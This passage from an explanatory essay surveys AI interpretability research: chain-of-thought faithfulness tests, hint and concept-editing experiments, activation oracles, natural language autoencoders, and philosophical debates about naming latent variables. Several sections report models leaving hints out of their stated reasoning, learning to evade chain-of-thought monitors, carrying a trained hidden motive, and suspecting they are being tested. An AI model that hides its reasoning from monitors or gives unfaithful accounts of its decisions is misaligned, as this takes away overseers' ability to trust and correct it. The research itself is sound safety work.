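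If a model gives the same answer after most of its written reasoning is removed, it did not need that text to reach the answer. The text may still describe steps that the model can also carry out internally. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a test for this possibility, in which researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step and then ask the question again. If the answer changes, the model was using that knowledge, even if it did not need the written step. Unlearning can damage other knowledge too, so the test needs a comparison in which the model unlearns the knowledge behind an unrelated step.

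If editing the text changes the answer, the text had some causal role, but the model may not have used the words in their ordinary sense. It could use a sentence to store information that only it can decode. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites an argument by Levy and colleagues that a chain of thought is better understood as an external part of the computation than as a message to a reader. It also cites evidence from Boppana and colleagues that models can keep writing long after their answer is fixed. A chain of thought can therefore contain a passage that determines the answer, followed by one that has no effect on it.

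### Changing one detail of the question

A question can contain many concepts that might influence the answer, and *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) estimates the influence of each. A language model lists the concepts, such as a patient's age or symptoms, and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers measure how much each change alters the distribution of answers, and how often explanations of the original answers imply that the concept mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures.

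Suppose that a medical question mentions a patient's age, a fever and a recent journey:

| Concept | Change in the answers when it changes | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 5 points | 90% |
| Fever | 40 points | 90% |
| Journey | 30 points | 10% |

The correlation is −0.24. The explanations are right about the fever, but they exaggerate the role of age and hide the role of the journey. Matton and colleagues found both kinds of error in real models. On questions about social bias, explanations sometimes hid the influence of a person's identity, and on medical questions they could mislead readers about which evidence mattered. On the bias questions, the older GPT-3.5 scored higher for faithfulness than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so more capable models do not always give more faithful explanations.

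The method covers causes that nobody deliberately added to the input, but it depends on edits that change only the intended detail. If removing the journey also makes the patient sound healthier, part of the measured effect comes from that difference. A high correlation also doesn't show that the explanation helped produce the answer, because a model could describe its own tendencies correctly afterwards.

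*It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) starts from the explanation instead. Researchers identify the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning, write a new prompt in which those factors differ, and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. This tests the causes given in the explanation, but it can miss any that were left out.

### Predicting the model's other answers

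An explanation of a predictor should also help people anticipate what it will do next. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigates its causes by editing the prompt.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names had misled the model, because when the investigators renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses. As this explanation predicts, the names "upper" and "lower" also cause the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppress it.

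An investigation costs about one or two dollars and produces facts about behaviour that don't depend on anyone's view of the model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change is at most 15. They don't assume the investigators' verbal explanations are correct, because these may miss important causes even when each experiment is sound. A good prediction also doesn't identify the mechanism. For example, the error with "upper" and "lower" could come from either a habit of matching words or a mistaken calculation triggered by the names.

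When they applied the system to models that reason before answering, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning. Comparable figures for the newest models are scarce. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure them differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't include them systematically in its safety reports. Mayne and colleagues, working outside the companies, have tested 18 frontier models, so a common comparison is at least feasible.

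### Leaving out a cause

Defenders of stated reasoning can object that omitting a cause is different from misreporting it. If a commuter blames her delay on a signal fault and doesn't mention the cold night that made the relay fail, nobody would call her explanation false. A chain of thought that listed every influence on the answer would be too long to read.

The objection is fair when the missing cause is only background, or when the stated reasons would have led to the same answer anyway. It is weak when the explanation makes readers expect the wrong behaviour. Suppose a model chooses option B on 20 of 100 questions, and on 80 of the same questions when a hint points to B. The hint then caused at least 60 of those 80 answers. If only 20 of the 80 chains of thought mention the hint, at least 40 leave it out and argue for B on questions where the model would not otherwise have chosen B.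 A reader who takes the argument as the reason will wrongly expect the model to choose B on the same question without the hint.

The purpose of the explanation also matters. A hospital needs to know that the networks that detected COVID-19 relied partly on the laterality marker, and an explanation that left out the marker would hide this.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) distinguishes omission from open justification in a related setting, where models had to stick to a source text but sometimes overrode it. GPT-4o mostly did so silently, reasoning about the document's structure without mentioning the override. In 65.1% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model instead argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The paper considers the open argument a danger to monitors because it looks responsible. But it is probably a better account of the predictor than GPT-4o's reasoning,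 since it at least tells readers that the model departed from its source and gives a reason they can test.

### Answers that need the reasoning

A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so hint experiments may make written reasoning look less faithful than it is on harder tasks. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues distinguish reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it. They repeated earlier experiments but made the unwanted behaviour difficult enough to require written steps, and the models then revealed the behaviour in their reasoning. The models could learn to hide it, but only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

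This is a good argument for monitoring long, complicated plans, because a model that can't work out a plan internally has to write some of it down. The argument applies only when the model needs written reasoning to use the cause in question, so a difficult diagnosis can still depend on a shortcut it doesn't mention. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. This doesn't contradict the argument, because making a question harder doesn't make a hint like "the professor says B" any harder to follow.

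Whether a task requires written reasoning also changes as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A newer model may therefore not need to write down its steps on a task where an older model did. Developers have to test this for each model, for example by comparing its accuracy with and without written reasoning.

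### Translating activations into text

If the decisive steps stay inside the network, researchers can try to read them from its activations. An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them in words. In the December 2025 paper *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced the name, building on earlier work. They trained the oracle on questions whose answers are known from the prompt, on yes-or-no classification tasks, and on predicting the words before or after the passage that produced the activations.

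An oracle can answer correctly without detecting what the network was computing. Activations contain much information about the surrounding text, so an oracle can reconstruct the text and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this text inversion. Suppose someone asks an oracle why a model is about to abandon its approach to a problem. If the preceding text contains an obvious mistake, the oracle can infer a sensible reason without detecting whether the model registered the mistake.

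To reduce this problem, Bauer and colleagues split a model's reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second half from activations in the first. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first half alone. The new oracles gave more specific answers and invented less, but they still made frequent errors. Checking whether several sampled answers agree also helps. On a task where a model concealed a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only items on which at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. This filter also can't catch an error that the oracle makes every time.

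A question can also suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles of this kind, rewording a question could shift the scores by ten percentage points in either direction. Their alternative, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), asks no questions. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads z and tries to reproduce h. Training has three steps:

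1. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many snippets of text. The researchers train the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each new activation. Reinforcement learning rewards those from which the reconstructor recovers the activation most accurately.
3. The reconstructor learns from the same pairs of descriptions and activations, and steps 2 and 3 run together on each new batch.

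Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction of the activation vector h. With the summaries alone, the reconstructor explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises this to between 60% and 80%. The descriptions often read like reports of thoughts, partly because the prompt for the summaries told Claude to focus on what a language model reading the text "must be 'thinking about'".

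### How a false text can reconstruct an activation

Reconstruction can't fix the meaning of the descriptions, because two meanings could change places without affecting the score, as with the passages that Hu and colleagues sampled. Write V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor, and let σ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one. Replace V with V′ = σ∘V and R with R′ = R∘σ⁻¹. Then

R′(V′(h)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

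If σ swaps "signal fault" and "missing driver", every description of a late train becomes wrong, but the reconstructions are just as good as before. Such a code is unlikely, because the first training step establishes a style and a penalty then discourages drifting from it.

The evidence suggests that these NLAs have no extensive private code. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a rewrite with the same meaning worsened reconstruction only 2.1% as much as substituting a description of a different activation.

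False details are a much larger problem, because they can carry useful information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) includes an example where the source text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description mentions "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. These names could still help the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about someone's real name.

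Lek and colleagues tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A separate language model read only the descriptions and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, or picked the true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared each claim in the descriptions with the source:

| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
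|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The last column measures how often claims are unsupported by the text, and some of those claims may be true of the model's internals. For example, a claim that the model plans to end a line with "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word hadn't yet appeared, even if the activation encoded that plan. But many of the unsupported claims, such as those with invented names, are about the text itself and are wrong.

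Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harms reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Yet the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in their NLAs for Claude models, and in three NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that reconstruction is a poor test of whether a claim is true because it may depend strongly on the claim's wording even when the content is false.

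The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left average to zero, so the best reconstruction is no better than before. A guess of "right" doesn't improve either. Its squared error is 0 or 4, for an average of 2, the same as without the description. Lek and colleagues therefore trained the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit a description. This kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of unsupported claims, although the new objective may still reward false wording.

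Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully in one released NLA, using the NLA's reconstructor to judge which of two texts fitted an activation better. The original description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. In another 35 cases, it was compared with a copy in which one claim had been changed to something absent from the conversation. The original won only 60.2% of the time, about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The original descriptions probably contained errors too, which makes this second result harder to interpret. Even so, it shows that a description can identify an activation without settling whether a particular claim in it is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same distinction philosophically, arguing that a successful reconstruction shows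 that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that it describes what the activation does.

### From descriptions to tests

An intervention can provide the missing evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". This is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme, but weaker evidence that it contained a plan, because a vector made from text about mice might promote "mouse" even if the model had no plan.

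The same question arises for claims that a model privately suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions indicated such a suspicion on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers sampled 50 positions in each response and counted the response if any one description mentioned a test. If the positions were independent, a rate of 0.6% per position would produce the 26%. The ordinary conversations serve as a control, so something in the activations probably does differ. Making test prompts more realistic also tended to reduce the measured suspicion. But Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation encoding benchmark formatting or an artificial style would respond in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

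NLAs have helped with at least one task where researchers knew the answer. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an AI auditor to find it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. Because the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, some of what it wrote about the motive may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. Such text would still be useful to an auditor, but it would not faithfully describe the activation.

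The benefit did not extend to naturally occurring behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Access to activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders did not improve the agent's predictions for either model they studied. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour, but NLA outputs contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The agent had to guess whether the detail caused the behaviour from the fact that both were mentioned.

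Lindsey nevertheless considers translation into text tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. That limited role seems right, because invented details are tolerable in a monitor if people investigate what it flags, as they did when they traced the answer 491 back to its source. The absence of a flag is much less informative. In Anthropic's blackmail test, NLAs revealed suspicion of a test less often than the model's own written reasoning did, and even descriptions of positions right next to a written statement of suspicion did not mention it.

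## When an identified variable is a meaningful hypothesis

Researchers could easily label an activation "suspects a test" when it encodes benchmark formatting. More precise measurement would not correct the label, and neither would a proof that no other variable fits the data. Identifiability theorems determine a variable's values up to some equivalence class, but people still have to work out what those values measure.

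### Naming a variable by its strongest examples

Suppose the railway analyses its records of 1,000 mornings and recovers, up to scaling, a latent variable that tracks how many drivers miss work. Heavy snow keeps many drivers at home on 20 of the mornings, and on the other 980 the variable rises and falls with flu and school holidays. To name the variable, an analyst looks at the 20 mornings with the highest values, finds that it snowed on all of them, and calls it "snow". The label fits every morning the analyst checked, but it explains none of the variation on mornings without snow. If the variable's value is 5 on the snowy mornings, and has mean 0 and variance 1 on the rest, snow accounts for only a third of its total variance.

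The scaling constant can also be negative. A second laboratory might recover the same variable upside down, so that its strongest examples are the mornings when almost every driver came to work. Its analyst might call the variable "payday". Both laboratories would get a perfect recovery score. (Sparse autoencoder features can't be negative, so they avoid this particular problem.)

Analysts can catch many such mistakes by checking a name against the variable's whole range of values, and by changing the thing the name refers to and seeing whether the variable responds. But Joshi and colleagues point out that a network may contain structure that people have no word for, and that someone may then have to coin one.

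### Newman's objection

One way around the problem is to stop naming variables and claim only to have found a structure. Joshi and colleagues favour reading identifiability theorems this way, as results about which relations one can recover, not which entities exist. Philosophers call this position structural realism, and its best support comes from the history of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* gives the example of chemists who believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier's oxygen theory replaced theirs, and phlogiston turned out not to exist. Yet both theories treated combustion and respiration as the same kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse.

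In 1927 Bertrand Russell defended an extreme version, in which we can know nothing about the unperceived world except its structure. The mathematician Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that we would then know almost nothing about it. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a set of dots, one for each person, if a line joins two dots exactly when the corresponding people know each other.

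Suppose a researcher claims that four hidden causes of delay form a chain, but can't identify the causes or the relation that links them. Any four objects form a chain under some relation, because we can list them in any order and relate each to the next. In logic, a relation is a set of pairs. Four objects have six unordered pairs and therefore 2⁶ = 64 possible relations of this kind, 12 of which are chains. All 64 exist whatever the objects are, so the researcher's claim could only be wrong about the number of causes.

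Newman thought it would hardly help Russell to answer that he meant real relations and not arbitrary lists of pairs. If four events are named a, α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links a to each of the others and no other pair. This relation is trivial but genuine. Russell could then have insisted on important relations, but Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations when we know only which things they connect. He concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as causal proximity, and so give up the claim that we know only structure.

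The modern version of the argument uses Ramsey sentences, which replace every theoretical term with "something". Part of the commuter's theory becomes "something happens on 20% of mornings and makes the train late 90% of the time". Demopoulos and Friedman argued in 1985 that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if the theory is consistent, its observable consequences are true, and the world contains enough objects.

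The percentile construction is the latent-variable version of Newman's argument. It works on any continuous data, so a researcher who allows arbitrary mixing says nothing about the data by claiming to have found independent latent variables. Requiring linear mixing makes the claim testable, because most distributions are not linear mixtures of independent variables. But the claim is still about the distribution of the observations. If the mixing is invertible, each recovered variable is a function of those observations, and that function exists whether or not the variable corresponds to a separate thing in the world.

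Some philosophers reply that a structural claim may be restricted to natural or causal relations. Demopoulos objected that people can make significant claims about unnatural relations too. His objection may be a good one against a general theory of meaning, but the causal reply works well for latent variables. Joshi and colleagues define structure by what an interpreter can change and what happens as a result. "We hired more drivers, and this variable fell" has content because everyone understands what it is to hire drivers. Theorems that allow unknown interventions provide less of this content. They show that some intervention changed some variable, but someone still has to find out which.

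### Simplicity depends on the vocabulary

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, choosing the simplest does not work as a general rule, as Goodman's "grue" example shows. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

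The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his argument that logic and grammar give no reason to call "green" simpler than "grue", even though the definition of "grue" mentions a time. Let "bleen" be the same as "grue" with the colours swapped. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so their definition of "green" would mention a time, and the two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical.

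Methods that look for the sparsest model have the same weakness. Suppose a railway has a northbound and a southbound line, and a fault on either line delays only the trains on that line. The severities of the two kinds of fault are independent Gaussian variables with the same variance, so the data don't determine the rotation. If the railway records the delay on each line, the true model has two connections and any model that blends the faults has four, so a method that picks the model with the fewest connections will find the true one.

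Suppose the railway instead records the total delay and the difference in delay between the lines. Each kind of fault now affects both columns, so the true model has four connections. The sparsest model has two, and its latent variables are "overall trouble" and "imbalance between the lines". The two tables contain the same information, but the same method finds the faults from the first and blends of them from the second.

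Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many more past predictions than "grue", and when two hypotheses have equally good records, Goodman favors the one with the better entrenched word. This describes how people choose, and Goodman thought no deeper justification was possible. It lends some support to predictors whose hypotheses are ordinary sentences, since their words have long records of use. But it also counts against new concepts, even good ones such as "gene", which had no entrenchment when Johannsen coined the word in 1909.

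### The general factor of intelligence

In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this by a general factor, g, that affects performance on all of them. Critics have long accused psychologists of reification, or naming a factor and then treating it as a thing. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who made this complaint in 1984. He thought that using "verbal ability" as a name for what certain tests have in common was only a shorthand for their correlations. He still thought latent variables were useful to a scientist who already has a theory and is willing to let them represent its concepts.

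Godfrey Thomson had shown in 1916 how a general factor can appear without a general cause. Suppose the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If test i uses a share pᵢ of the abilities and its score is their sum, the correlation between tests i and j is about

pᵢpⱼ / √(pᵢpⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ.

Three tests that use 64%, 49% and 36% of the abilities have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. A model with one general factor and loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 gives exactly the same correlations. Those loadings are unique up to sign, but nothing in Thomson's imaginary mind corresponds to the factor.

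Even some experiments can't distinguish the two accounts. If better schooling improved every small ability by the same amount, scores on the three tests would rise in the ratio 0.8 to 0.7 to 0.6, just as if g had risen. Practising one ability that only two of the tests use would be more informative. Scores should rise on those two tests alone, which is hard to explain by a change in a single factor that affects all three.

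Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argued that latent variable models make consistent sense only if the variables are real. On their account, the variable exists independently of the model, and differences in it cause differences in test scores. They also warned that models of differences between people don't show that the same variable is at work within each person. Supporting that conclusion requires a model of what happens in individuals.

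By this criterion, g could summarize the correlations perfectly and still not be a real attribute. The criterion seems right for anyone who wants to explain why people differ or to change their abilities. Everitt's more modest reading is enough for an employer who only wants to predict one test score from another.

### Variables that another model must contain

If names are unreliable and we can learn almost nothing from structure alone, it would help to know which variables a completely different model would also need. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain the observations with different latent variables. The question is when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses.

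Both agents' variables must satisfy a mediation condition, which requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent once the latent variable is known. Bob's variable then accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Alice's variable must also satisfy a redundancy condition, which requires that either observation alone be enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. We can determine the temperature from any reasonably large part of the gas, and the detailed states of two distant parts are nearly independent once we know it.

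The theorem has a short proof in the exact case:

1. By redundancy, Alice can compute her variable from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and she always gets the same value.
2. Fix the value of Bob's variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so Alice's two computations are independent as well.
3. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Each value of Bob's variable therefore corresponds to a single value of Alice's.

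The converse is also true. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since the two are trivially independent once either is known. If Alice's variable has to be a function of whatever Bob chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real variables satisfy these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits and prove that

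H(Alice's variable | Bob's variable) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where H is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's variable once we know Bob's, and the two errors measure how far Bob's variable is from perfect mediation and Alice's from perfect redundancy.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates perfectly. The majority side in the first batch is almost redundant, because it is nearly always the majority side in the second batch too. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first batch's majority side is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits.

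The majority side is not itself a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority side can account for at most one bit. Someone who knows only that heads were the majority in the first batch can't tell whether to expect 510 heads in the second or 990. The bias accounts for much more of the shared information, but a batch reveals it only roughly, so it is only approximately a natural latent.

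The approximations limit the theorem's practical use. The error bound grows with the number of observations, so treating each of 1,000 die rolls as a separate observation gives a poor guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them into two batches of 500. The guarantee can also fail if the two agents' predictions agree only approximately, as those of two trained networks would. Even a small average error can include important errors. If Alice's and Bob's variables disagree at random in 1% of cases, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, but those might be the cases in which someone has tampered with the camera. For many sets of observations, no useful natural latent exists at all.

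A natural latent is very useful where one exists. The commuter who watches one train can't determine whether there is a signal fault, and her remaining uncertainty averages 0.36 bits. Suppose the same fault affects twenty trains, each late with a probability of 90% if there is a fault and 10% if there isn't, as before. If she watches any ten of them, her remaining uncertainty averages only about 0.002 bits. The fault variable is then very nearly a natural latent over two groups of ten trains. Any model that makes the same predictions and explains why both groups run late on the same mornings must contain this variable in some form.

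But that other model may label the variable "driver shortage", and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either name. It guarantees that each model's variables can be translated into the other's, but not that either model correctly describes the cause.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Many scientists live comfortably with more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian account uses the position x and velocity v. It finds the path that makes the sum over time of

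L = ½mv² − ½kx²

stationary, which means that small changes to the path leave the sum almost unchanged. The result is m dv/dt = −kx. The Hamiltonian account uses position and momentum p, and calculates how both change from the energy:

H = p²/2m + ½kx²,  dx/dt = p/m,  dp/dt = −kx.

Substituting p = mv turns either set of equations into the other. Physicists use whichever is more convenient and don't expect an experiment to decide between them.

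Pragmatists conclude from such cases that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what they care about. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this standard for neural networks. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that some interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations from their method still met the goals of prediction and manipulation. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that the wish for a single explanation may partly reflect a human need for closure.

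Explanations can also coexist because they answer different questions or leave out different details. For example, a timetable planner and a signal engineer can give different but correct explanations of a late train. But this doesn't account for the many explanations Méloux and colleagues found for their XOR networks. They deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, but these still disagreed about what the network computed or where it did so.

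The best reply to the pragmatists is that explanations that fit the existing data equally well may predict different results when someone changes the system. The two formulations of mechanics still predict the same motion if someone stiffens the spring or attaches a heavier weight. But "signal fault" and "driver shortage" may predict tomorrow's delays equally well, yet if the railway replaces its signals, the delays will stop under the first explanation and continue under the second. Two of the XOR interpretations likewise predict different results when an experimenter forces a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

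Prediction and control therefore differ more than the pragmatic view suggests. A passenger who only needs to know when to leave home can use either explanation, but the railway has to choose between them before it spends money on signals. Even so, the railway's explanation only has to be unique enough to settle what would happen under the actions it is considering.

### Claiming only what the rivals share

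Researchers who can't narrow a class of explanations to one can still report what all the explanations in the class have in common. Economists call this set identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it from 1989 on. The identified set contains every value of a quantity that is compatible with the distribution of the data and the stated assumptions.

The commuter and her neighbour can use this approach. Suppose they agree that a fault makes the train late between 80% and 95% of the time, and that without a fault it is late between 5% and 15% of the time. If a and b are these two probabilities, the fault rate must be π = (0.26 − b)/(a − b), and the probability of a fault on a late morning is πa/0.26. Trying all the permitted values gives the widest range in the table, and the other rows show what more precise knowledge would achieve:

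| What they know | Fault rate | Probability of a fault on a late morning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two ranges | 14% to 28% | 50% to 86% |
| A fault delays the train exactly 90% of the time | 15% to 25% | 51% to 86% |
| Without a fault, the train is late exactly 10% of the time | 19% to 23% | 69% to 70% |

They can already agree that when a train is late, there is at least a 50% chance of a signal fault. They can also see that the next step is to study mornings without faults, which would almost settle the answer they want. Studying what happens during faults would hardly narrow it.

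This approach is more honest than choosing one explanation and presenting it as the only one, but it has weaknesses. If the assumptions are false, the true value may lie outside the set. If they are weak, the set may include every possible answer, as it did for the claims on which Ann and Ben disagreed. A researcher also has to find all the members of the class before reporting what they share. The language models in the HypoSpace experiments missed many of the causal graphs that fitted the data, and a conclusion that holds in every graph they listed might be false in one they missed.

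Newman's objection also applies to what the explanations in a class have in common. They may all include a hidden variable with the same distribution, but this adds little to the description of the data. A shared prediction about the effect of a specific action is much more informative. If all the remaining explanations imply that hiring twenty more drivers would halve the delays, the railway can act on that without knowing which explanation is right.
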